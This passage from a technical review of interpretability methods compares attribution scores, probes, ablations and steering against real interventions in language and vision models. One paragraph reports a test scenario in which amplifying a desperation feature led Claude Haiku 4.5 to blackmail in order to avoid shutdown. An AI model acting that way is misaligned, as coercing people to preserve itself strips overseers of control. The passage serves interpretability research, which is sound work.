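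Mean correlations were somewhat lower on two other image generators, at 0.62 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 for SD3.5-medium, with 80 graphs for each. The team took the 86 original targets from its own case studies, so they are not an independent sample, but it selected the pairs within each graph by a fixed rule.

### Finding the components that matter most

None of these tests directly measures how many of the most important features a score would find. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports a version of this measurement for flyvis, a much smaller network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to remove each class separately and obtain the true ranking.

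Dhawan did this for two responses to moving patterns in each of ten trained copies of the network. He compared the true effects with scores from edge attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of removing a connection. When removal means setting the connection to zero, the estimate is the connection's strength multiplied by the slope of the response. This estimate resembles an edge weight in an attribution graph, but it isn't the influence score, and the network isn't a language model.

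He also tested two other ways of removing a connection, replacing its signal either with an average from other videos or with the signal from the other moving pattern. Only some of the scores were built for the same replacement as the test.

| Score built for | Replacement tested | Spearman for the two responses | True top 20 found in the score's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 and 0.89 | 10.0 |
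| Zero | Average | 0.19 and 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Average | Average | 0.88 and 0.86 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Other pattern | 0.28 and −0.03 | 9.6 |
| Other pattern | Other pattern | 0.81 and 0.76 | 11.4 |

A score with a strong overall correlation can miss many of the most important connections. In the first row, the Spearman correlation is about 0.9, but the score missed half of the top 20. In the second row, the correlation is close to zero, yet the score found nearly as many of them. The best score in the comparison found only about 13 of the 20.

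Many of the misses were close. When the score matched the replacement by an average, 72 of the 400 most important connections (20 for each of 20 cases) were outside the score's top 40. Integrated gradients, a related method that averages the slope over several intermediate steps, left 127 outside its top 40.

Inhibition was about as common among the missed connections as among all the connections with the largest true effects, although Dhawan had predicted it would be more common. Half of the 72 misses and 44% of the 127 were inhibitory, compared with 43 to 46% of the whole group. An earlier version of the analysis had seemed to show an excess of inhibitory misses, but its replacement signal was an average from the same video, which leaked information about the stimulus. The excess disappeared when he used averages from other videos.

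This result doesn't rule out problems with inhibition in attribution graphs, because every connection in flyvis receives a score, whereas inactive features in an attribution graph have no influence score.

### Matching the score to the ablation

The low correlations in the table come from asking the score to predict a different intervention from the one for which it was built. The same problem can arise with influence. An edge weight uses the source's full activation, so it describes what would happen if the activation fell to zero. If a researcher instead replaces the activation with a reference value, the corresponding first-order effect is

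(activation − reference value) × linear effect

Suppose Q's activation is 2 on this prompt and also averages 2 on similar prompts. Replacing the activation with this average changes nothing, although Q's influence is 0.5 and setting its activation to zero lowers L from 6 to 2. Q matters to the answer, but it doesn't help explain why this prompt differs from the others.

To predict the effect of replacing a feature's activation with a reference value, one can recalculate the edge weights using the activation minus the reference value. If the activation is below the reference value, this difference is negative and the feature's effects change sign. Dhawan made the equivalent correction by subtracting the estimated contribution of the replacement signal, and the mean correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.87.

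Multiplying every feature's activation by the same factor causes less trouble. Multiplying by −1, for example, changes each activation by twice as much as removing the feature would, so the ranking of features would stay the same if effects were linear. In practice the ranking may still change, because larger changes make features more likely to cross their thresholds.

### What a high influence score justifies

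A high influence score is a good reason to test a feature before others on the same prompt. Influence predicted effects on the output better than activation or direct edge weight did in Anthropic's test, and calculating it takes far less computation than ablating every feature. If one feature has a much higher score than another, we can expect with moderate confidence that removing it will have a larger effect, but a small difference in scores is not enough to expect this.

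There is little evidence for more than this. A survey from September 2026 found no standalone faithfulness audit of attribution graphs. *FlyHack*, which appeared in October, tests other attribution scores, and Mazur and colleagues tested graphs that they had made for image generators with their own method. The evidence here on the influence score in language models still comes mainly from Anthropic's two tests on 20 prompts.

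A high influence score doesn't mean that removing the feature will change the model's answer, because even the highest-ranked feature may have a small effect. Ameisen and colleagues often find that setting features to zero is too weak to change the model's prediction meaningfully, so they set them to negative multiples of their original activations instead. The score also doesn't predict the direction of a change.

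A low score is also a weak reason to dismiss a feature. Pruning hides low-scoring features from the diagram, so a researcher who tests only the visible features can't discover that a hidden one matters. Ablating a sample of the hidden features on the same prompt helps estimate how many important ones the graph leaves out. Features of similar influence are a better comparison for testing whether a proposed feature is special, because their scores predict that removing them would have about the same effect.

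Testing the highest-ranked features one at a time doesn't show that they form a complete circuit either, even if the ranking is correct. When Dhawan ranked the connections by their true individual effects and set all the others to zero, the network needed a median of 320 of its 604 connections to reproduce most of its behaviour. Removing one connection from an intact network measures its contribution while all the others are present, not how many of them it needs to work.

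## Why activation and correlation do not show what an intervention will do

Many circuit claims start from activation instead of influence. A researcher notices that a feature is active on the word "Texas", or more active on prompts where the model refuses, and expects that changing the feature will change the behaviour. Activation was the weakest of the three predictors in Anthropic's ablation test. One reason is that a feature can respond to something in the prompt without having much effect on the answer.

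### Features that detect and features that drive

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which mainly affect the tokens it produces. They studied sparse autoencoder features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted on the logits directly. This method multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the model's output weights.

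The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature is most active that also appear in its list. The output score requires an intervention. The team ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

output score = change in (1 − r / V) × p

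where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce a token from the list.

The team scored 100 random features from each layer. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

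A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Amplifying it did not steer the text meaningfully. At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Even features that score high on both measures can have effects that their labels don't suggest. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses". A researcher who looked only for more uses of "contact" could wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

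Selecting features by output score made steering more successful, as measured by the average number of listed tokens in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. This average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Favouring late layers doesn't explain the whole gain, because late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before selection.

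Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the output score and the measure of success both come from amplifying a feature and looking for the same 20 tokens. A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model grades the steered text for the intended concept, fluency and relevance to the instructions. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their selected features with the lower scores reported by the benchmark's creators. In their own run, selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average grade by 86% in layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% in layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470).

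A feature with a low output score can still be part of a circuit. The score measures the feature's effect on a fixed list of words after one neutral prompt. A middle-layer feature that acts through later features can be a necessary step towards an answer even if it scores low on both measures.

### Why natural prompts leave the effect open

Data on activations and outputs, however carefully collected, cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention. Guo and colleagues prove this in five steps.

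1. On each prompt, the model's internal activity at a given layer is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the model turns that point into an output, such as the log-probability of an answer.
2. A set of natural prompts gives a set of points, which differ from one another only in some directions.
3. An intervention adds a multiple of a feature's decoder vector, which may move the activity in a direction in which none of the prompts differ.
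4. Take the function that turns activity into output, and add a term that depends only on movement in this unexplored direction. The new function gives the same output on every prompt, but a different response to the intervention.
5. Every statistic calculated from the prompts is the same under both functions, so it cannot show which response is the right one.

Suppose the activity has two coordinates, x and y. One prompt gives the point (0, 0) and an output of 0, and another gives (2, 0) and an output of 4. The functions 2x, 2x + 5y and 2x − 5y all fit these observations. If an intervention adds 1 to both coordinates, the output changes by +2, +7 or −3 depending on the function, so the observations do not determine even whether the output rises or falls.

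The proof also applies to correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests and the coefficients of probes (simple models that predict an output from internal activity). The proof assumes that nothing else known about the model rules out the alternative functions.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues grouped prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, so that comparisons within a group would not merely reflect differences in these. Nearly all of each steering change, more than 99.9% of its length for the typical feature, lay outside the directions in which a group's prompts differed. This figure is so high partly because no group had more than 11 prompts. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, and even GPT-2's activity has 768 coordinates at each token. More prompts would cover more directions, and they do not claim that natural text as a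 whole leaves them unexplored.

The argument shows that correlations are not guaranteed to predict what an intervention will do, but it does not show that they are usually wrong. It also applies only to someone who has just observations to work from. Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate the slope of the output in any direction, including directions in which no prompt moves the activations.

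### Three ways a probe can mispredict

A correlation can also mislead when the prompts do explore the right direction. To show how, Guo's team compares two predictions of an intervention's effect. The first comes from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the observed outputs and multiplies its slope by the average size of the change. The second is the first-order effect. On each prompt, it multiplies the change by the model's own slope at that point, and it then averages the results. The difference between the two has exactly three parts:

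probe's prediction − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* appears when the output curves between the observed points. Suppose a coordinate of the model's activity is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The output equals the coordinate at both points, so the probe's slope is 1. But the slope of the cube is 3 at both points, so a small push changes the output three times as much as the probe predicts.

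The *omitted-variable term* appears when the probe's slope for one quantity includes the effect of another that changes with it. Suppose two coordinates are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect. The same can happen with features that are always active together.

The *edit-gradient covariance* appears when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together. Ablation can produce it because ablation removes more where the feature is more active, whereas adding the same amount on every prompt can't. Suppose the activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is a quarter of the activation squared. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average amount removed is 1, so the probe predicts a fall of 0.5. The model's slope is 0 where the activation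 is 0 and 1 where the activation is 2, so the first-order effect is 0 on the first half of the prompts and −2 on the second, an average fall of 1.

In this last example, the probe correctly predicts the effect of the full ablation. The output stays at 0 on half of the prompts and falls from 1 to 0 on the others, so it falls by 0.5 on average. The three terms explain why a probe differs from the first-order effect, and the effect of a large intervention can also differ from it.

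An ablation's average first-order effect is the average amount removed times the average slope, plus the covariance between amount and slope across prompts. In the four models that Guo's team tested, the covariance was the larger term for 17 to 52% of the combinations of feature and task, and including it reversed the sign of the estimated effect for 4 to 26%. To predict an average ablation effect, researchers should therefore multiply activation by slope on each prompt before averaging.

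### Predictions compared with real interventions

The four models were GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The team selected candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how well their activations explain the output while allowing for dependence between features.

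Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Removing the feature it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Removing the first-ranked feature changed the model's activity four times as much as removing the 23rd, so its small effect was not due to weak activation. The model's slopes predicted both results well. For the first-ranked feature, the predicted change was 0.012 standard deviations of the log-probability and the measured change was 0.015. For the 23rd, they were 0.224 and 0.201.

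This example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule required the features selected by slope to have the larger effect as a set, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, removing the lower-ranked feature raised the answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

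A broader test removed features one at a time and checked whether each prediction had the right sign. Among removals with any effect, the gradient (the model's slope on that prompt) gave the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35%.

The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted exactly zero for any feature inactive there, and the test counted each zero as wrong. These figures therefore do not show that the probe usually predicts the opposite of what happens. The team later tried probes that average over all positions, which removed nearly all the zeros. The sign of their predictions still differed from that of the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, which is better than the original figures suggest but close to guessing on some models.

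Probes also overestimated the size of effects. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small push. The gradient estimate had the right sign for all 380 of these features and almost exactly the right size.

The gradient gives an unreliable estimate of an intervention's effect when the intervention is large. The researchers moved the model's activity along each feature's direction, first by the feature's maximum observed activation and then by five times that amount. They counted an estimate as failing if the measured effect differed from it by more than 50% of the estimate.

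| Size of push | FDFI-selected features for which the gradient estimate failed | Combinations of model and task where the gradient ranked the strongest feature first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum activation | 4–24% | 16 of 28 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 65–74% | 5 of 28 |

Choosing at random would put the strongest feature first in about three of the 28 combinations, so the gradient was only slightly better than chance at five times the maximum activation. FDFI's ranking put the strongest feature first in three combinations at the smaller push and two at the larger one. The measured effects combine a push in each direction, so a push in only one direction may depart from the estimate at a smaller or larger size than these figures suggest.

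The slopes were also useful for choosing features to remove. The team used some of the prompts to select sets of up to ten features, then removed each set on other prompts. In all 28 combinations tested, removing the set selected by first-order effect changed the answer's log-probability more than removing the set selected by correlation. It also had a larger effect than removing the set selected by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average difference from FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks.

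### Telling similar features apart

Of the two "green" features in the example, only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when inhibited. Anthropic's researchers found the likely reason by listing the later features that each one connects to most strongly. They ranked the connections using TWERA, which weights each connection by how the features it links are active together, so connections that matter on ordinary text rank higher.

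The feature that had no effect connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which programmers use to specify colours. The other connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter for a question about these codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Inhibiting a feature can therefore have no effect on one prompt but change the answer on another, even though the feature's description stays the same.

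To see whether downstream connections help more generally, the team collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The researchers varied the information it received and repeated each ranking with the candidates in different orders. They scored the position of the correct feature as

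normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that Claude always ranked the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

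With only the texts, Claude did little better than guessing. The tokens that a feature promotes directly, found with the same logit lens that Arad's team used for its lists, hardly helped. Downstream features helped more, but most of the error remained. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing.

Activation examples performed near chance partly because the researchers chose features whose descriptions looked alike. The result shows that activation examples can't reliably separate such features. This doesn't mean they are uninformative about features in general. The gain from downstream features is also uncertain, because there were only ten groups and no error estimates. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

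The researchers amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where the model could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that caused the model to blackmail.

### Correlation across prompts

A researcher might instead measure whether a feature contributes more on prompts where the behaviour is more common. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this measure against interventions. The ADAG system automatically builds attribution graphs from a model's MLP neurons, groups neurons with similar roles into clusters and describes each cluster in words.

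They applied it to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give unsafe medical advice, and to 150 variants of that prompt. For each of 20 clusters, they calculated how strongly the cluster's attribution correlated with the rate of unsafe answers across the variants. Then, on the original prompt, they set each cluster's activations to zero or doubled them, and generated 50 answers each time. With the activations unchanged, 28% of the answers were unsafe.

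If the correlations reflected causal effects, removing a positively correlated cluster would lower the rate and doubling it would raise the rate. Removing or doubling a negatively correlated cluster would have the opposite effects. In the full results, only a minority of clusters show this pattern.

| Effect of the two changes on the rate of unsafe answers | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Both as the correlation suggests | 4 |
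| One as the correlation suggests, the other no change | 1 |
| Both opposite to the correlation | 5 |
| Both raised the rate | 10 |

Each rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so many of these changes could be due to chance, but a few are too large for that. Removing one cluster lowered the rate from 28% to 0% and doubling it raised the rate to 52%, although its correlation of −0.41 suggests that it protects against unsafe answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that this cluster supports following instructions in general. If so, the model may be unable to give unsafe advice without it, even though other factors determine which variants succeed.

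The strength of a correlation did not reliably predict an intervention's effect either. Two clusters with correlations of −0.70 and +0.71 had large effects in the expected directions. But removing the cluster with the strongest correlation, +0.74, raised the rate to 46%, and doubling that cluster also raised it, to 42%. No correlation could predict both increases, because a correlation implies that removing and doubling a cluster move the rate in opposite directions.

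The team correlated activation multiplied by gradient, not activation alone, so including the gradient didn't prevent the mismatch. Part of the mismatch may be a real difference between prompts, since the correlations cover 150 variants and the interventions cover only one prompt. To explain behaviour on one prompt, a researcher therefore needs to intervene on that prompt, even if the correlation across others is strong.

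### When activation helps

Researchers don't need to test ablating a feature that is inactive throughout a prompt, because setting it to zero changes nothing. But the feature may still have an effect if steering switches it on, or if it becomes active when a researcher changes another feature.

Activation also helps describe when a feature responds. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image models. After seeing examples of images with high and low activation, a language model predicted which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. It was right 68 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding reconstructed images that showed the effect of weakening or strengthening the feature raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time. The task favours activation evidence because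 it involves predicting activation, but it shows that such examples are useful for checking a feature's label.

Activation predicts effects better when combined with a slope. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues looked for features of small image patches that support a given feature of the whole image. They scored each patch feature by multiplying its activation by the slope (the target's sensitivity to it), then adding the absolute values over the relevant patches. Steering along the highest-scoring features changed the image more stably, and the target more consistently, than steering along the full gradient. The full gradient includes directions that match no feature in the image, so screening by activation may have helped. But using a few learned features instead of every direction may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

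To first order, the effect of ablating a feature depends on both its activation and the slope, while the effect of a fixed-size push depends only on the slope. Activation is most misleading when a researcher uses it alone to rank features, predict whether the answer will become more or less likely, or choose between features that are active on the same words.

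## Choosing the intervention

In the three-feature example, removing P leaves L at 6 because R compensates. If a researcher holds R at its original value, removing P lowers L from 6 to 4. Both results are correct, because the first experiment measures P's total effect on L and the second measures only the effect that doesn't pass through R.

Researchers have to decide which model to change, how far to change a feature, how many features to change together, which layers to apply the change to, and whether to let attention respond. These choices determine which part of a circuit claim the result can support.

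### The original model or the replacement

Changing a feature in the local replacement model shows what the graph predicts. Unlike a sum of edge weights, this prediction accounts for features that switch on or off. But the result can't confirm the graph, because the graph describes that same replacement model. To test whether a feature affects the output or another feature, researchers have to make the same change in the original model and compare its response with the prediction.

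Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared their responses, using the 18-layer model and freezing attention in both. One layer after a change, the effects on the two models' internal activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

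The direction of the effects was predicted more accurately than their size. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation factors caused the errors in size, which were worse with larger transcoders. It is therefore safer to predict whether a feature's activation will rise or fall than by how much, especially when the feature is many layers away.

### The reference value in an ablation

Setting a feature to zero tests its whole contribution, while setting it to its average over similar prompts tests only the effect of its departure from that average. Setting it to its value on a contrasting prompt tests whether the feature carries the difference between the two prompts.

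The reference value can also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which removes information about the prompt. Spoofing can make a model treat the prompt as a different one, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over a set of prompts. Any constant removes all the information the component carried about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. This method was tested on GPT2-small, using sentences that require the model to name the person who receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as setting the output to zero and 33% as much as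 setting it to its average. Most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero was therefore due to the choice of zero.

The problem is probably smaller for transcoder features, because zero is their normal value on most tokens. But it could affect a feature, such as "this is a math problem", that is active on nearly every prompt of a task. The best-constant method doesn't work on a single prompt, because the constant that does the least damage there is the original activation.

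An ablation that resets features to a reference value can make them more active. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Certain "gate" features promote the answer "No", and the injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset up to 200 gates to the activations they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, although it makes the gates more active. Setting the gates to zero would have suppressed them further, so it could not have tested whether their suppression was necessary for detection.

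### Negative steering

Anthropic's team usually multiplied activations by −1 in their acronym and addition studies, because setting them to zero often had too weak an effect. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation.

They suspect that these strengths are necessary because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes the features' roles correctly. Two limitations they discuss could contribute to this. No single layer range captures a feature's entire effect, and several features often play similar roles, so a researcher may leave some unchanged. Error nodes could also carry part of the same signal.

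A simple calculation shows how this would work. If the chosen features carry a fraction f of a signal, multiplying their activations by m leaves

remaining signal = 1 − f + f × m

If the features carry a fraction f of the signal, multiplying them by m = 1 − 1/f removes the whole signal. The factor is −1 if they carry half of it and −5 if they carry a sixth. This assumes that effects are linear and that the rest of the signal stays the same.

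If a group needs strong steering because it is incomplete, adding the missing features should reduce the strength required. If adding them doesn't, the steering may be working for another reason, such as pushing the model into a state that it never reaches on natural text. Transcoder activations are never negative, so even −1 is a value the feature can't take without intervention.

Groups of features also need interventions of different strengths. In the acronym circuit, inhibiting the "say _A" group at −1 had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG", but inhibiting it at −5 had a clear effect. "Say _A" contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it acts on the logit mainly through another group.

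Negative steering gives better evidence about which features respond than about what the new answer means. In the sum 36 + 59, inhibiting the features for a final 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a final 9 should give 92, but it gave 91. Inhibiting either digit's features did weaken the features for the last digit of the sum, as the graph predicted, and left those for its approximate size mostly intact, which supports the arrows in the graph.

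### Amplification

Amplifying a feature shows what it can do, which may differ from what it contributes on the prompt. The table gives L when a researcher multiplies P's activation from its original value of 10.

| P's activation multiplied by | L if R can respond | L if R stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
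| 5 | 10 | 14 |

Up to three times P's natural activation, R falls by exactly as much as P's direct contribution rises. At three times, R reaches zero and can fall no further, so amplifying P beyond that point raises L. A researcher who tested P only at five times its natural activation would see L rise from 6 to 10 and might conclude that P supports the answer, even though removing or doubling P has no effect on L.

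Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 2026) report a similar mismatch in real models. They used attribution graphs to find features that Qwen-3 models use to extract facts from conversations and to answer from stored memories. They then multiplied these features' activations and measured how many facts the system recalled.

| Activations multiplied by | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
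|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 54.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| 0 | 53.6% | 79.4% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 83.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

In the smallest model, removing the features barely changed recall, but multiplying them by five cut it by more than half. When they were multiplied by ten, recall was about the same as without intervention. A researcher who tested only one strength could have concluded either that these features were crucial or that they were irrelevant. The results were consistent only in the 8-billion-parameter model, where removing the features sharply reduced recall and every amplification raised it slightly.

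Researchers should test several strengths, including some within the feature's natural range, and state how they set them. The same number can have different effects depending on whether it multiplies, replaces or is added to the activation. Multiplying the activation does nothing to an inactive feature. Setting the activation to 5 amplifies a feature whose activation is 2 but inhibits one whose activation is 10. Adding a fixed amount always changes the activation in the same direction, but by a different proportion on each prompt.

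Inhibiting something upstream may have the same effect as amplifying it. In Gemma 3, for example, the gate features were most active when no concept was injected, and many became less active when researchers moved the model's activity far enough either way along a concept's direction.

### Side effects

Steering also changes features outside the proposed circuit, and these changes may cause the observed effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured them for 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, by adding one unit of each feature's decoder vector at the last token of many different texts.

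He recorded each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the logits in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. A feature with low stability may support an answer on one prompt but not on another. High collateral spread means many other features could explain the result.

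Duan found that a feature's stability and collateral spread can be partly predicted before steering, using statistics such as how close its decoder vector is to those of other features. Selecting features by these predictions helped on new texts, but the benefit differed between models. In GPT2-small, the selected features were more stable and had lower collateral spread. Only the improvement in stability was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the reduction in collateral spread was clear in Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so no single rule identifies features that will steer cleanly.

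When testing a proposed circuit, measuring an intervention's side effects is safer than predicting them. Researchers can record all later features during the intervention and count how many outside the circuit changed. If many did, a change in the answer still shows that the intervention affected the output, but it gives little evidence that the effect came through the circuit's features.

### Averaging the slope over the steering range

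The model's slope at one strength is unreliable for predicting the effect of a large push, but researchers can improve the estimate by averaging the slope over the whole range. Suppose a researcher raises P's activation from 10 to 50. At 10, the slope of L is zero because P's two paths cancel, so the predicted change is zero. At 50, R is off and the slope is 0.2 per unit, so the predicted rise is 8. The slope is 0 from 10 to 30 and 0.2 from 30 to 50, so its average is 0.1. Multiplying this average by the 40-unit increase in P gives the correct rise of 4.

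The averaged slope also corrects the earlier prediction that removing Q would lower L by 6. As Q falls from 2, L falls by 3 per unit until Q reaches two thirds, where R switches off. The average slope between 2 and 0 is therefore 2, which gives the correct fall of 4.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses this approach to explain which features carry the effect of an injection. It defines a feature's importance as

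importance = (1 / ΔL) × ∫ (∂L/∂A) × (∂A/∂s) ds

Here s is the strength of the injection, A is the feature's activation, L is the output being explained and ΔL is the total change in L. The first slope measures how much the output depends on the feature, and the second measures how much the feature responds to the injection. The integral adds up their product as the injection goes from zero to full strength. Across all the features in one layer of the residual stream, the importances add up to 1, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

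Calculating this at K strengths takes about as much compute as running the model 4K times, however many features there are. The calculation helps explain why a strong intervention worked, but that intervention still doesn't test the feature's natural role. In the example, the calculation would correctly attribute a rise in L to P at five times its activation, even though P makes no net difference at its natural strength.

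### One feature or a supernode

Several features often have the same role, so removing one may have little effect while the others remain. Changing the whole supernode, the group containing these features, better tests whether that role matters to the output. It also avoids an arbitrary choice between near-duplicates, such as the three features that respond to "Digital".

The result of intervening on a supernode, a group of features, applies to the group and not to each member. One feature may be responsible for the whole effect, or two members may oppose each other. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later features in the same direction. They form the groups by hand, so they have some freedom to choose groups that produce the expected result. Fixing the groups before running the interventions removes that freedom.

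The effects of changing features one at a time don't reliably add up to the effect of changing them together. Removing P alone leaves L at 6, and removing Q alone lowers it to 2, so the separate effects are 0 and 4. Removing both lowers L to 0, an effect of 6, because P's direct contribution disappears and R has no input left to compensate with. Testing features both individually and together can reveal this kind of dependence.

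### Which layers to change

Adjusting a cross-layer feature's output at each layer as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues do not intervene this way.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes one unit to the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4. In the original model, the MLP in layer 3 produces its unit by copying what layer 2 wrote, and the MLP in layer 4 copies layer 3. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts one unit at each layer:

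- Layer 2 falls from 1 to 0.
- Layer 3 has nothing left to copy, so its MLP produces 0. Subtracting one unit gives −1.
- Layer 4 copies the −1, and subtracting one unit gives −2.

The total falls from 3 to −3, twice the intended change.

Constrained patching prevents this by calculating all the new MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
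2. Choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, multiply the change in the feature's activation by its decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the recorded MLP output.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values.
4. After the last layer of the range, let the MLPs respond normally and measure the effects.

In the example, all three layers would end at 0. The disadvantage is that the MLPs within the range can't pass on any knock-on effects. If a researcher changes a feature over layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may respond, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 overwrite some or all of the effects of that response.

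Iterative patching includes these knock-on effects:

1. Change the feature's activation and add the resulting change to the residual stream.
2. At the next layer in the range, recalculate the transcoder features from the changed stream. Some may rise or fall, and others may switch on or off.
3. Add the outputs of these recalculated features to the stream and repeat until the end of the range.
4. Put the resulting stream back into the original model and let it continue.

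The effects within the range now come from the transcoder instead of the original MLPs. Each recalculation introduces an error that carries into the next layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing edges. Hanna and colleagues explain that the circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained patching and a mode for direct effects. Researchers following the same published method can therefore measure different effects if their software settings differ.

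The result of constrained patching can depend on where the range ends. Suppose P makes its whole direct contribution to L in layers 1 and 2, and R is in layer 4. If the range ends at layer 2 or 3, R can change when P is removed, and L stays at 6. If the range includes layer 4, R's output is fixed and L falls to 4. A researcher who tried every range and reported the largest effect would report a fall of 2, even though removing P has no total effect.

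In the acronym study, Anthropic's team used the range that suppressed the logit most for each supernode. Even an irrelevant feature will usually have more effect over some ranges than others, so its largest effect overstates its typical one. If the effects over ten ranges varied independently and at random around zero, the largest fall in the logit would average about 1.5 standard deviations. Neighbouring ranges tend to give similar results, so the real bias is probably smaller. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is coarse, partly because of this selection.

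It is better to choose the layer range from the graph before measuring its effect. The "Analytics" features in the acronym circuit act on the answer mainly through features in layers 13 and later. The team therefore expected the effect of inhibiting them to level off before the range reaches layer 13 and to shrink as the range extends further, because constrained patching then holds the later features fixed. Comparing the whole curve with this prediction tests more of the claim than reporting only the largest effect. If researchers select the range by its effect, they can avoid selection bias by choosing it on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another.

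### Frozen or free attention

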